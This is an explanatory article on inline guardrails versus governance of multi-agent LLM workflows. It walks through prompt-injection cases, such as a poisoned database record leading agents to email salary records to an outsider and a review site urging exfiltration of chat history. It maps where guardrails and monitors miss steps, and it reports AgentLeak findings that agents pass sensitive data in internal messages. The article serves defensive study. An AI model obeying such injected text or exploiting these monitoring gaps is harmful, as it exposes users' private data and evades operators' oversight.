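# Guardrails on a single language model compared with governance of a multi-agent workflow

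## What are a guardrail, a multi-agent workflow and workflow governance?

Guardrails and workflow governance are ways to control software built on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, while it runs. An inline guardrail checks the text going into a single model, the text coming out, or an action the model proposes, and can allow, change or block it. Workflow governance covers several models that work together on one task. Its rules and records apply to all of them and cover who may act, who may message whom, what data may pass, and how an operator stops or undoes a bad step.

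Guardrails came first, and developers built the early ones for conversation. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) presented a toolkit from the chip maker NVIDIA that lets a developer keep a chatbot off harmful topics, hold it to a fixed dialogue path or set its style of language. Later that year, *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced a language model from Meta built to classify the messages between a person and a chatbot by type of risk. Filters like these suit a program that only produces text. Language models now also book flights, execute trades and manage computing infrastructure, according to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), the launch post for an open-source set of controls on such activity. In a survey of the research, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) conclude that safety now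 concerns how a whole system behaves and what it does in the world, as well as the content of its inputs and outputs.

### Agents, alone and in groups

The word "agent" long had no agreed meaning, but the programmer Simon Willison thinks engineers have now more or less settled on a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function outside the model, such as a database query or an email service, and a tool call is the agent's request to run it.

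*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines the agent loop formally. At each turn, the model reads the history so far and chooses a tool call. The environment returns an observation, the surrounding program appends both to the history, and the next turn begins. In symbols, h(t+1) = h(t) ⊕ (α(t), o(t)), where h is the history, α is the tool call, o is the observation, and ⊕ means appending. When the history of a long task exceeds the amount of text the model can take in, the program cuts some of it, which leaves the agent with an incomplete record of the task.

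The loop also exposes the model to prompt injection. A model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of its tools as one stream of text. Someone who can edit a web page or a database record can hide instructions there, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user.

A multi-agent workflow puts several agents on one task. Often an orchestrator, which can be an agent or an ordinary program, splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product in which a lead agent plans the research, starts several subagents that search in parallel, and assembles what they find. Each subagent has its own history, and what one agent learns reaches another only as a compressed message. Kim and colleagues count this loss of context among the basic drawbacks of using several agents.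 It also matters for safety, because no single agent has all the information.

Agents can also share work without an orchestrator staying in charge. In a handoff, one agent transfers a task to another. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes this from an arrangement in which a manager agent calls a specialist as it would call a tool and stays responsible for the reply. Some workflows also have shared memory, a store that several agents read and write, so one agent can influence another without sending it a message. A false or malicious entry can stay there long after the agent that wrote it has finished.

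A workflow's topology is the pattern of who can message whom. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, all messages go through one hub, usually the orchestrator. In a mesh, every agent can message every other. Kim and colleagues call the star "centralized" and the mesh "decentralized", and they also study a hybrid, which is a star with some direct links between workers. Five agents have four links in a chain or a star and ten in a mesh, which has n(n − 1)/2 links for n agents. An operator who controls the hub of a star can inspect all traffic between agents there, but a mesh has no single point that all traffic passes through.

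### One workflow in ten events

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), which presents an Oracle system for protecting groups of agents, uses a small office task as an example. A user asks for statistics about a company's departments to be emailed to a recipient the user names. An orchestrator assigns a database agent to retrieve the statistics and a notification agent to send them. The paper treats a running workflow as a sequence of events, each with a type, sender, receiver, content and context. This task has ten events.

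| No. | Event | From | To | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User request | User | Orchestrator | The statistics wanted and the recipient |
| 2 | Message to the database agent | Orchestrator | Database agent | The retrieval task |
| 3 | Query | Database agent | Database | A request for data |
| 4 | Query result | Database | Database agent | The data |
| 5 | Reply | Database agent | Orchestrator | A summary of the data |
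| 6 | Message to the notification agent | Orchestrator | Notification agent | The summary and the address |
| 7 | Send call | Notification agent | Email service | The finished email |
| 8 | Send result | Email service | Notification agent | Success or failure |
| 9 | Reply | Notification agent | Orchestrator | A delivery report |
| 10 | Final answer | Orchestrator | User | A confirmation |

The topology is a star with the orchestrator as its hub. The orchestrator remains responsible throughout, so there is no handoff in OpenAI's sense. There is also no shared memory. Two of the ten events (1 and 10) pass between the user and the system, and a filter designed for a chatbot could check only these two. Of the other eight, four pass between an agent and a tool, and four pass between agents.

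Event 7 is the only event with an irreversible effect outside the company's systems, and its content depends on almost everything before it. Kachuee and colleagues point out that an instruction hidden in the query result (event 4) could cause the workflow to disclose private records or notify someone the user never authorised.

### What each approach observes and remembers

Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform defines a guardrail as a named collection of controls. Each control specifies a risk, where to scan for it and how to respond. The platform offers four scanning points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool points apply only to agents and are still in preview. Products differ in where they run these checks, and some apply the input check only to the first agent in a chain. A guardrail therefore covers some part of one agent's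 traffic.

A guardrail usually retains little information about earlier steps. In introducing its Agent Control Specification, a common format for rules on agents, Microsoft writes that input and output classifiers "often only see isolated text". They do not automatically receive information about which tool is about to run or what the agent has already read. Microsoft's example is a password-like token that lets an agent post to Slack, the workplace chat service. Using the token to post a meeting summary is harmless, but the same permission becomes a risk once the agent has opened a confidential document.

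Workflow governance tries to supply the missing history. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, express a governance policy as a function:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity, P is the path of steps it has completed, s\* is the step it proposes to take next, and Σ is a record, shared across all agents, of facts such as who has read which category of data. The output is the probability that the proposed step violates the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only A and the type of action in s\*. A content filter uses little more than the data in s\*. Only a policy that also uses the path can allow external emails in general but forbid them after the agent has read confidential data.

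When a workflow has several agents, one agent's path may not be enough to detect a violation. In the ten-event workflow, one agent reads the database and a different one, the notification agent, sends the email. The notification agent's path contains no database query, so a rule that checked only that path would not detect a violation. The shared record Σ has to connect the query to the email. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank that keeps an information barrier between its advisory and trading sides. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but their interaction breaches the barrier.

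Their framework is conceptual, with no experiments, but working systems use the same idea. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, whose rules can trace an event's origin through any number of earlier events, including those of other agents. Kachuee and colleagues use a control plane, a central component that registers the agents and applies rules on routes, permissions and checks. They also use a short written contract for each agent's role.

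### Coverage

Whether a control prevents a given violation depends on its coverage, which has three parts, any of which can be missing while the other two are in place. The event must reach the control. The control must be able to detect the violation from the event itself and anything it has stored about earlier events. Its verdict must arrive in time to stop the event.

Suppose that the hidden instruction has worked, and the notification agent is about to email individual salary records to an outsider. Suppose also that the operator has a control that receives all ten events and can halt any of them, but its rules evaluate each action separately. Events 3 and 7 both pass, because the database agent may query the database and the notification agent may send email. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes this gap in its Agent Governance Toolkit. Where the rules permit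 both database reads and Slack messages, an agent could read the customer list and post it in a public channel. Microsoft is working on policies that evaluate sequences of actions. A filter for personal data might catch the salary records in event 7 from their content alone. But Kaptein and colleagues note that such a filter can find a social security number in an email but cannot detect that the sender had just read restricted deal data.

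Moving the personal-data filter to the final answer would not stop the salary records from leaving. The filter would recognise such records, and it can hold the answer back until it has finished checking, but the final answer, event 10, contains only a confirmation that the email has gone out. The records left earlier, in event 7, which did not pass through the filter.

Sometimes an operator cannot fix this by moving the filter. Kachuee and colleagues distinguish agents whose runtime lets a guardrail inspect and stop their actions from opaque agents, typically other companies' services, which expose only their messages. If the notification agent were opaque, the operator could inspect events 6 and 9 but not events 7 and 8.

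A check can also come too late to stop an action. An auditor who reads the logs the next morning can see event 7 in full and identify the outside address with certainty, but the email has already arrived. Kaptein and colleagues call this retrospective mode and regard it as a fallback for when the operator can access logs but cannot intercept actions. Live checks can be late as well. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* offers developers a blocking guardrail, which finishes before the agent starts, or a parallel one, which runs alongside the agent to save time. If a parallel guardrail checks the user request, the database agent may already have run its query by the time the check finishes. That is tolerable for a query that only reads data, but it would not be for the send call.

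A verdict may come too late to stop one event but in time to stop a later one. For example, if a check on the query result finishes only after the database agent has replied to the orchestrator, it is too late to stop events 4 and 5, but an operator who can halt the whole workflow still has time to prevent event 7.

### Products that do some of both

Product names are a poor guide to these distinctions, because a governance product can include a guardrail that screens messages between agents. Google sells a content filter called Model Armor, which scans prompts among other things and looks like a typical guardrail. According to Google Cloud, it can also screen the traffic between agents that passes through another product, Agent Gateway. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* describes a gateway that has a registry of approved agents and tools, blocks every connection that no access rule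 permits, and includes Model Armor as its content filter.

MAS-Guard has "guard" in its name and calls itself a guardrail framework, yet it contains a control plane and rules on routes between agents. Microsoft's toolkit has "governance" in its name and handles messages between agents, yet its policy engine is stateless, meaning that it keeps no record from one decision to the next. (A separate component does maintain a trust score for each agent.)

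Under the Agent Control Specification, the rules a company can enforce depend on how it installs the software. Each request is evaluated separately, so earlier tool calls, the sensitivity of data already read, and any approvals affect the result only if the program running the agent includes them in the snapshot it submits with the request. A company that submits only the current tool call gets something close to an inline guardrail. If its program collects and submits the history of every agent in the workflow, the same software can enforce the rule that the salary email broke.

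## How does an inline guardrail check a single model?

An inline guardrail captures a piece of text, scores it and compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to allow, change or block the text. Products differ in how they produce the score and in whether the model has to wait for it.

### From captured text to verdict

In the office workflow, the operator could check the user's request (event 1) by placing Llama Guard 4, the latest version of Meta's safety classifier, in front of the orchestrator. The program running the orchestrator would then copy the request into a prompt for the classifier. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the prompt's layout: a list of 14 categories of unsafe content, such as violent crimes and self-harm, then the conversation, then an instruction to assess only the last message. The classifier, itself a language model, answers "safe", or "unsafe"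 with the codes of the categories violated. A separate prompt for checking the model's reply also includes the user's request, because a reply can be hard to judge without it.

A language model assigns a probability to every word it might produce next, including the classifier's one-word answer. The probability of "unsafe" as the first word can serve as a score between 0 and 1, as Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains for an earlier version of the classifier. The developer picks the threshold at which a request fails, so a request that scores 0.6 fails at a threshold of 0.5 and passes at 0.8.

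Other guardrails don't use a trained classifier. A rule in ordinary code can search for text in the format of a card number, and it always gives the same result for the same text. A general-purpose model can also do the checking, as in an example in OpenAI's *Guardrails* where a separate agent decides whether a customer is asking for help with maths homework.

Developers using Bedrock, the model platform of Amazon Web Services (AWS), can choose an interface that applies a policy and returns a verdict, or one added in June 2026 that returns only scores and lets them set the threshold in their own code. Jinno (2026), in *InvokeGuardrailChecks API has been added to Amazon Bedrock!*, tested the newer interface and found that an insulting sentence scored 0.6 in English and 0.2 in Japanese. A developer who tunes the threshold on English text could therefore let the same insult through in Japanese.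 Microsoft uses severity levels instead of a number. A filter set to "low" flags content of low severity and anything worse, so it is the strictest setting, although Microsoft's documentation labels it the least restrictive.

A program can mask personal data and send the rest of the text instead of blocking all of it, because Bedrock's newer interface reports where each item of personal data begins and ends. If a Bedrock guardrail does block a request, the user gets a message that the operator has configured, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*.

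The check can also fail, for instance because the classifier's server is down. OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the guide to a library of ready-made checks, says that by default the request then goes through as if it had passed. A developer has to switch on a strict mode to stop it. The checks in NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* instead stop the request if they cannot produce a verdict.

### Blocking and parallel execution

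Every check takes time. *DreamGuard* (2026), which compares guardrails for agents, measured between 0.13 and 0.45 seconds per call for Llama Guard 4, and a large model acting as judge can take longer. If a check takes half a second and the main model takes two seconds to reply, the user waits two and a half seconds with blocking execution and two seconds with parallel execution.

Parallel execution is the default in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents. Little can go wrong with a chatbot that only writes text, because if the verdict is "unsafe", the program discards the unfinished reply and the operator has only paid for some wasted computation. With an agent, the guardrail raises an error that halts the run but does not undo tool calls the agent has already made. OpenAI therefore advises developers to choose blocking execution if starting the main agent too early would be expensive or risky.

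Developers face the same choice on the output side. OpenAI provides examples of a fast version, which streams the reply to the user while the checks run, and a slow one, which validates the whole reply before showing any of it. With the fast version, a user may read a harmful sentence before the checks finish. NVIDIA's software can stream text as the model writes it, but it holds back any tool calls until they are complete and have passed their check. This seems the better compromise for agents, since a harmful tool call usually does more lasting damage than a harmful sentence.

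### The main kinds of guardrail

Llama Guard 4 is a trained safety classifier with 12 billion parameters. It runs on a single graphics processor and accepts both text and images. Developers can replace its 14 safety categories with their own. NVIDIA, which hosts the model, lists only one category for tool calls, the abuse of code interpreters. *AgentTrust* (2026) objects that Llama Guard moderates content without assessing what an action does. According to the paper, Llama Guard's verdict on a command that deletes every file depends on the surrounding text, whereas the important fact is that the deletion can't be reversed.

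**Programmable dialogue rules.** NeMo Guardrails has grown since its 2023 debut. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists checks on input, retrieved documents, the course of the dialogue, tool calls and output. The dialogue rules apply across several turns, so the product keeps some memory of a conversation.

As of late 2026, NeMo also has an experimental engine that applies deterministic checks to tool calls, which developers must switch on. The model may call only tools that the developer has declared, and the arguments must fit the declared format, so a weather tool that requires a city will not run without one. However, an email tool would accept any well-formed address, including an attacker's. When a tool returns its result, the engine checks that the result belongs to an earlier call and has the right structure, but it does not check the content for safety, so an instruction hidden in a database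 record would pass. If a developer misspells the name of one of these checks in the configuration, the software can fall back to the older engine, which runs none of them, and give only a warning in the log.

Guardrails AI, an output validator, checks that a model's output has the form another program expects, such as a record with certain fields, and prompts the model to try again if it does not. This description comes from Microsoft's *Competitive Comparison*, which adds that Guardrails AI does not control actions before they run. Microsoft has an interest in that claim because the comparison promotes its own governance toolkit. The document also dates from early 2026, and its similar claim that NeMo does not govern tool calls no longer matches NVIDIA's documentation.

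**Cloud moderation services.** In Microsoft's Foundry, a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the one on its underlying model. For example, if the model has a strict filter for violent content but the agent's guardrail checks for violence only in the user's input and the final output, Foundry ignores the model's filter and doesn't scan tool calls or tool results for violence. Foundry's scanning of tool calls is still in preview.

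Amazon Bedrock's built-in checks cover the prompt and response of each model call. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* says they don't cover the parameters an agent passes to a tool, the content a tool returns, or data moving between agents at the tool layer. AWS publishes code for three extra checkpoints (before the agent starts, before a tool runs and after it returns), but developers have to install them.

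*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes a set of three guardrails for agents, which Meta uses in production. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that scans incoming text for phrasing typical of attempts to override a model's instructions. AlignmentCheck is a language model that reads the agent's reasoning and looks for departures from the user's goal. CodeShield analyses the agent's code without running it and rejects insecure patterns.

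Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* shows how these components work together. In one example, a travel agent reads a review site where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send out the user's chat history. PromptGuard scans the page, and if it detects the attack, the program drops the page. If PromptGuard misses it, the agent may start to summarise the chat history. AlignmentCheck can then detect that this is unrelated to planning a trip and halt the agent before it sends anything. In another example, a coding agent copies an insecure database query from a popular post. PromptGuard has no attack to detect, but CodeShield rejects the code until the agent fixes it.

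*Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports the developers' results. The bundle cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.7% on AgentDojo, a simulated environment for attacks on agents. On a private dataset, AlignmentCheck alone caught 83% of attacks with false alarms on 2.5% of harmless cases, but Chennabasappa and colleagues call it experimental. Meta's *Llama Protections* advises developers to combine several guardrails because none prevents every risk.

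### Missed violations and false alarms

Lowering the threshold catches more violations and also blocks more harmless text. How much this matters depends on how rare the violations are. Let r be the share of attacks that a filter catches, f the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags, and p the share of messages that are attacks. The proportion of alarms that are real is then:

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

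Suppose a filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. If 1,000 out of 100,000 messages are attacks, the filter catches 990 of them and also flags 990 of the 99,000 harmless messages, so half of its alarms are false. If only 100 are attacks, the same filter catches 99 and wrongly flags 999 harmless messages, so about ten out of eleven alarms are false. In a workflow with many checks, the false alarms from each check also add up.

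Tests on agents show the same effect with less accurate filters. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) includes a detector that ranks an attacked run above a harmless one 88% of the time. With attacks in 2% of runs and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it gave 12 false alerts for each true one. *StepShield* (2026) uses a test set in which 8.1% of the agents' runs had gone wrong. A language model acting as judge caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the rest, so 60% of its alarms were real. A set of fixed patterns caught 86% but also flagged 78% of the harmless runs, so only 9% of its alarms were real.

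A 1% false-alarm rate is somewhat optimistic for ordinary text too. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) found that Llama Guard rejected 1.8% of 1,805 harmless prompts. *PGuard* (2026) reports that the family of guardrails it introduces blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text queries in real traffic, depending on the version.

The rate can rise much further when harmless text resembles an attack. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven prompt injection detectors, three of which they trained themselves. They fixed each detector's threshold in advance, then ran the detector on ordinary test data and on 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security and system prompts. Two people checked a sample of 200 of these prompts and agreed in 199 cases on whether the text was harmless.

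The best detector that Shire and Kim trained wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless text, but it flagged 31% of the 872 harmless security-related prompts from public datasets. Raising the threshold did not solve this, because many harmless prompts received high scores. In one training run, about a third of all the harmless security prompts scored 0.9 or higher. Adding similar harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written for the benchmark, but many remained on the prompts from public datasets. Shire and Kim designed these prompts to be difficult, so 31% is not an estimate for normal traffic, but it suggests how often the detector might flag harmless prompts from a company's security staff.

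They also tested four existing products with their default settings:

| Detector | Injections caught | Harmless security-related prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 86% | 22% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94% | 80% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 37% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 42% | 18% |

The lowest catch rates partly reflect what Meta built these models for. Llama Guard classifies harmful content in general, and PromptGuard is meant to detect a particular style of attack. But on this evidence, PromptGuard would miss most injections if a developer used it as a general injection filter.

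*From Detection to Decision* (2026) is even more pessimistic, concluding that none of the detectors it tested was fit to block text automatically at a low false-alarm rate. The detectors included a language model acting as judge. On a mixture of several public benchmarks, they caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks when their thresholds allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. Attacks made up 88% of this artificial mixture, but that share does not affect the catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

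Harmful content is easier to detect, at least in prompts. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guardrail models on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts and on 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning and final response. Three language models labelled each text by majority vote, and people reviewed the cases where the models could not point to supporting evidence. Scores are F1, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are real and has a maximum of 100. The best model scored 91 on prompts. Llama Guard 4 scored 67 on prompts, 63 on responses and 51 on reasoning, and the older Llama Guard 3 8B beat it on all three. Reasoning can contain dangerous details even when the final response is a refusal. Bedrock's standard checks exclude reasoning, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

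Judging tool calls is harder for models that weren't trained to do it. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* tested two customisable judge models on 13,054 function calls, many of them faulty. FlowJudge caught 4% of the faulty calls and GLIDER caught 32%. With three worked examples, FlowJudge caught 52%, but its verdicts on the same calls varied considerably between runs. In the same test, a detector called Sentinel caught 82% of injections in emails but only 2% of those in tables, so a good result on one type of document may not carry over to another.

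### The case for a guardrail

Guardrails make these errors, but they are quick to add. With OpenAI's library, a developer replaces the usual client software with a version that includes the checks, supplies a short configuration file, and leaves the rest of the program almost unchanged. AWS also lets a company require guardrails on every model call in an account, so protection does not depend on each development team remembering to add them.

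Guardrails are also independent of the model they protect, so an operator can replace the model and keep the checks. OpenAI's library works with models from other companies, and Bedrock offers the same safeguards across the models on its platform. This independence also helps against attacks, because text that makes the main model break its rules does not automatically get past a separate classifier. Many injection detectors only label text, so they cannot follow an attacker's instructions, though carefully altered text may still cause them to give the wrong label.

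The best argument for output filters is that they check text just before a person reads it. Many harms, such as abuse, encouragement of self-harm or the exposure of personal details, occur when someone reads the text, so a filter at this point can prevent them. It can usually recognise harmful text without knowing what came before, and it can work whether the cause was a malicious user, a poisoned web page or an ordinary mistake by the model. For a chatbot without tools, this may be most of the protection the operator needs.

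### What a check without memory cannot know

The detectors that Shire and Kim tested are stateless, and a stateless check can catch a violation only if it is visible in the one piece of text the check receives.

Some requests are harmful only in combination. A user can spread a forbidden request over several innocent-looking messages, and *HE-Guardrail* calls such attacks an important limitation of current guardrails. Checking each action separately also fails to limit totals. If a shop's agent may refund up to $100 without approval, a check on each refund would allow ten refunds of $90 to the same customer.

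Other violations depend on where something came from. A guardrail can't tell from an email address alone whether the user or an attacker supplied it. NVIDIA's check on tool results compares each result with an earlier call, but it relies on the conversation history that the application sends with the request. NVIDIA notes that this establishes consistency within the request, not where the result came from. If a faulty application invented both a call and its result, the pair would pass the check.

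In tests on whole agent runs, *StepGuard* (2026) found that content guardrails generally struggle when a judgement depends on tool use and several steps of context. *DreamGuard* found that Llama Guard 4's F1 ranged from 28 to 78 across four sets of agent runs. On the set with the lowest score, it raised no false alarms but caught only 16% of the dangerous runs.

Developers can give a guardrail more history. Llama Guard 4 accepts a whole conversation but classifies only the last message. AlignmentCheck follows an agent's reasoning throughout a task, so it can detect a travel agent collecting chat history. But it needs a trustworthy statement of the goal to compare that reasoning with. In the office workflow, the notification agent gets its task from the orchestrator. If the orchestrator's message already contains an attacker's address and is AlignmentCheck's only statement of the goal, sending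 the email appears consistent with that goal.

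## Which steps of a workflow do single-model guardrails leave unchecked?

A developer using OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, can attach guardrails to every agent in a workflow, but some may never run. According to OpenAI, an input guardrail runs only if its agent comes first in the chain, and an output guardrail only if its agent gives the final answer. OpenAI designed them to check the user's input and the final reply, so neither kind covers the steps in between. A tool guardrail checks only the function it is attached to.

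In the ten-event office workflow, input, output and tool guardrails would leave the four messages between agents unchecked. These are the tasks the orchestrator assigns (events 2 and 6) and the replies it receives (events 5 and 9). An input guardrail and an output guardrail on the orchestrator would check the user's request (event 1) and the final answer (event 10). Tool guardrails can run both before and after a function, so guardrails on the database query and the email function would check the query and its result (events 3 and 4) and the send call and its result (events 7 and 8).

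The count of six assumes that both tools are function tools, meaning functions in the developer's own code. Tool guardrails do not cover tools that OpenAI hosts, such as web search, or the SDK's built-in tools for running shell commands and operating a computer. They also do not cover hosted connections that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to outside services. If the notification agent reached the email service through such a connection, tool guardrails would not cover events 7 and 8, and the count would fall to four. The operator would then have no check on the workflow's only irreversible step.

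An event can also be checked for the wrong risk. OpenAI's library of ready-made checks runs its prompt injection detector around each tool call but applies its personal-data filter only to an agent's input and output. If the orchestrator were set up this way, the personal-data filter would check events 1 and 10 but not event 7, where the salary records left.

### Agents called as tools, and handoffs

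The count also depends on how the agents call each other. The orchestrator in the office workflow stays in charge, so a developer would probably give it the other two agents as tools. The SDK's method for turning an agent into a tool has no option for attaching tool guardrails. However, in a February 2026 version of OpenAI's source code, that method starts a separate nested run each time the orchestrator calls a specialist. The specialist is both the first agent in that run and the one that produces the final output, so an input guardrail on the database agent should check the task it receives (event 2), and an output guardrail should check its reply (event 5). The same applies to the notification agent and events 6 and 9. This is an inference from the code, and a developer should test it before relying on it.

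| Guardrails in place | Events checked | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output guardrails on the orchestrator | 1, 10 | 2 |
| The same, plus tool guardrails on both functions | 1, 3, 4, 7, 8, 10 | 6 |
| The same, plus input and output guardrails on both specialists | 1 to 10 | 10 |

The extra checks in the last row can still come too late or fail to stop the workflow. Input guardrails run in parallel with the agent by default, so one on the notification agent could reject the task after the email has gone. When a nested run fails, the SDK by default sends an error message to the orchestrator's model and lets the workflow continue. A tripped guardrail should count as such a failure, so the orchestrator could reword the task and try again. The developer can instead choose blocking execution and have the SDK raise the error. According to OpenAI, the developer can also require approval before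 a specialist starts, or supply a function that validates the specialist's reply before the orchestrator receives it.

Handoffs leave a gap that is harder to close. Suppose the orchestrator hands the office task to the database agent, which hands it to the notification agent, which answers the user. The database agent is neither the first agent nor the last, so its input and output guardrails never run. The SDK also processes handoffs separately from function calls and does not apply tool guardrails to them, so no guardrail checks either handoff. A developer might well have given the database agent the strictest guardrails in the workflow because it handles the most sensitive data, but only its tool guardrails would run.

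### Checks beside the tool

OpenAI advises developers of manager-style workflows not to rely only on agent-level guardrails and to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. In a workflow that sends email, for example, agents can reach the email function by many routes, and a developer may later add or rearrange agents. A check on the function itself runs on every call, whichever agent makes it. Likewise, if the function requires human approval, the run pauses before sending the email, even when the call comes after a handoff or from inside a nested run.

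In OpenAI's guidance for authorised cybersecurity work, the program compares the target, action, arguments, caller's identity and time with the written scope of the engagement before each sensitive tool call. It pauses ambiguous or high-risk actions for a person to decide, and blocks them if the review times out.

Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents*, part of the documentation for its Agent Development Kit (ADK), describes a similar method. A tool receives some of its input from the model and some from the developer's program, and the model cannot change the program's input. In Google's example, the program supplies a list of permitted tables, and the query tool refuses any query that touches another table. The office workflow could use this method for email. The program would store the recipient that the user named in event 1, and the email function would refuse any other address,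 no matter what text reached the notification agent.

That rule would stop the salary email to an outsider, but it would not stop individual salary records from going to the right recipient when the user had asked only for department statistics. Google similarly notes that checks run before a tool may not work if the parameters lack the information needed to enforce the rule. A check beside the email function also does not cover earlier steps. By event 7, the database agent has already passed the records to the orchestrator, which has passed them to the notification agent, and copies may remain in both agents' histories and in the logs.

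### Other frameworks

Google's ADK lets developers apply checks more widely than OpenAI's agent-level guardrails do. A developer can attach a callback, a function that runs at a set point, to a single agent. Google's *Plugins* also describes plugins, which a developer registers once and which then run for every agent, model call and tool call in the application. A message from one agent to another normally ends up in the second agent's prompt, so a plugin that runs before every model call should be able to check all four messages in the office workflow. A plugin can also keep information between calls. Google's sample plugin uses this only to count how often agents and models run, but a developer could use it to record which agent has read what.

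In Python, ADK runs plugins in order and stops at the first one that returns a value. If a caching plugin comes before a safety plugin and returns a stored reply, the safety plugin's check at that point does not run. ADK also skips callbacks on individual agents if a plugin has already returned a value.

The agent framework Pydantic AI is closer to OpenAI's SDK. Its input guardrail checks the user's prompt on the first model request of a run and skips messages from other agents. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* warns developers not to treat such messages as checked user input. A sub-agent's output also reaches the model without that check, although it is labeled with its author. Pydantic AI's tool guardrails do not cover tools that run at the model provider, such as web search, or tools that the developer's application runs outside the framework. A misspelled tool name in the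 configuration can also leave a tool unguarded, and the framework warns about this only after a successful run.

Pydantic AI handles parallel checks more safely than OpenAI's SDK. The model can start generating a response while an input guardrail is still running, but its tool calls don't run until the guardrail returns a result.

CrewAI, a framework in which agents work through a list of tasks, lets developers validate the output of one task before it passes to the next. OpenAI's SDK has no such check on handoffs.

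### What agents put in their messages

The gap matters because messages between agents can contain sensitive data. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured what these messages contain. In one healthcare workflow they audited, a scheduling agent gave the user a clean appointment confirmation, but the message it had sent to a verification agent included the patient's complete medical record.

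The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, divided equally between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Half are benign and half include an attack. Each scenario has a task and a "vault" of sensitive fields, such as diagnoses or account numbers. Two domain experts rated how necessary each field was, and a field was allowed only if both thought the task definitely or probably required it. The median vault had 29 fields, of which the task needed three.

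El Yagoubi and colleagues ran every scenario on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. They excluded 21 incomplete runs, which left 4,979 pairs. A run counted as leaking if at least one disallowed field appeared in the final output, in a message between the agents or in shared memory. The detector searched for planted markers and known formats such as card numbers, then used a language model to find paraphrases. The language model found 82% of the detected leaks. On a separate test set, it missed 7.4% of leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless passages. An expert reviewed 100 of the detected leaks and agreed that 94 were leaks.

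| Where a disallowed field appeared | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

The final output leaked less with two agents than with one. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that the coordinator's more structured prompt may explain this, so the result does not prove that dividing the work protects privacy. The two-agent runs still leaked more overall, because most of them leaked in messages. Nearly every leaking run did so, and a monitor that read only the messages would therefore have caught almost all of them in this test. No run leaked only through shared memory.

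In 2,076 runs (41.7% of the total), the final output contained no leak but a message or the shared memory did. This percentage is a share of all runs, including those that did not leak, although the paper describes it as the share of violations that an output check misses. Among the runs that leaked, an output check would have missed about 60%.

| Model | Final output leaked | Messages leaked | Leaking runs with a clean output |
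|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 61% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 45% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's figures for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least in both places, but an output check would have missed a larger share of its leaking runs than of any other model's. Auditing only final answers could therefore be most misleading for the model that leaked least to users. The share of all runs with a clean output and an internal leak also varied by domain, from 25% in corporate work to 62% in healthcare.

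Attacks made little difference. Messages leaked in 69.3% of benign runs, 70.6% of runs with a weak attacker and 66.3% of runs with a strong one. The agents were mostly passing on more than the task required without an attacker's help. The paper also reports an attack success rate of 79.9%, but it counts an attack as successful if any protected field leaks through any channel, so the rate probably includes much leakage that would have happened without an attack.

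### How far to trust the AgentLeak figures

The largest qualification is that El Yagoubi and colleagues count unnecessary sharing inside a system as a "leak", even if no outsider ever reads the data. They defend this with the principle of data minimisation in European, American and Quebec privacy law, which limits the use of personal data to what a task requires. They add that extra copies increase the damage if an attacker compromises an agent or someone reads the logs. But they do not claim that each case is a breach of confidentiality. A company that trusts all its agents equally and secures its logs could reasonably regard many of the 68.8% as unnecessary but harmless.

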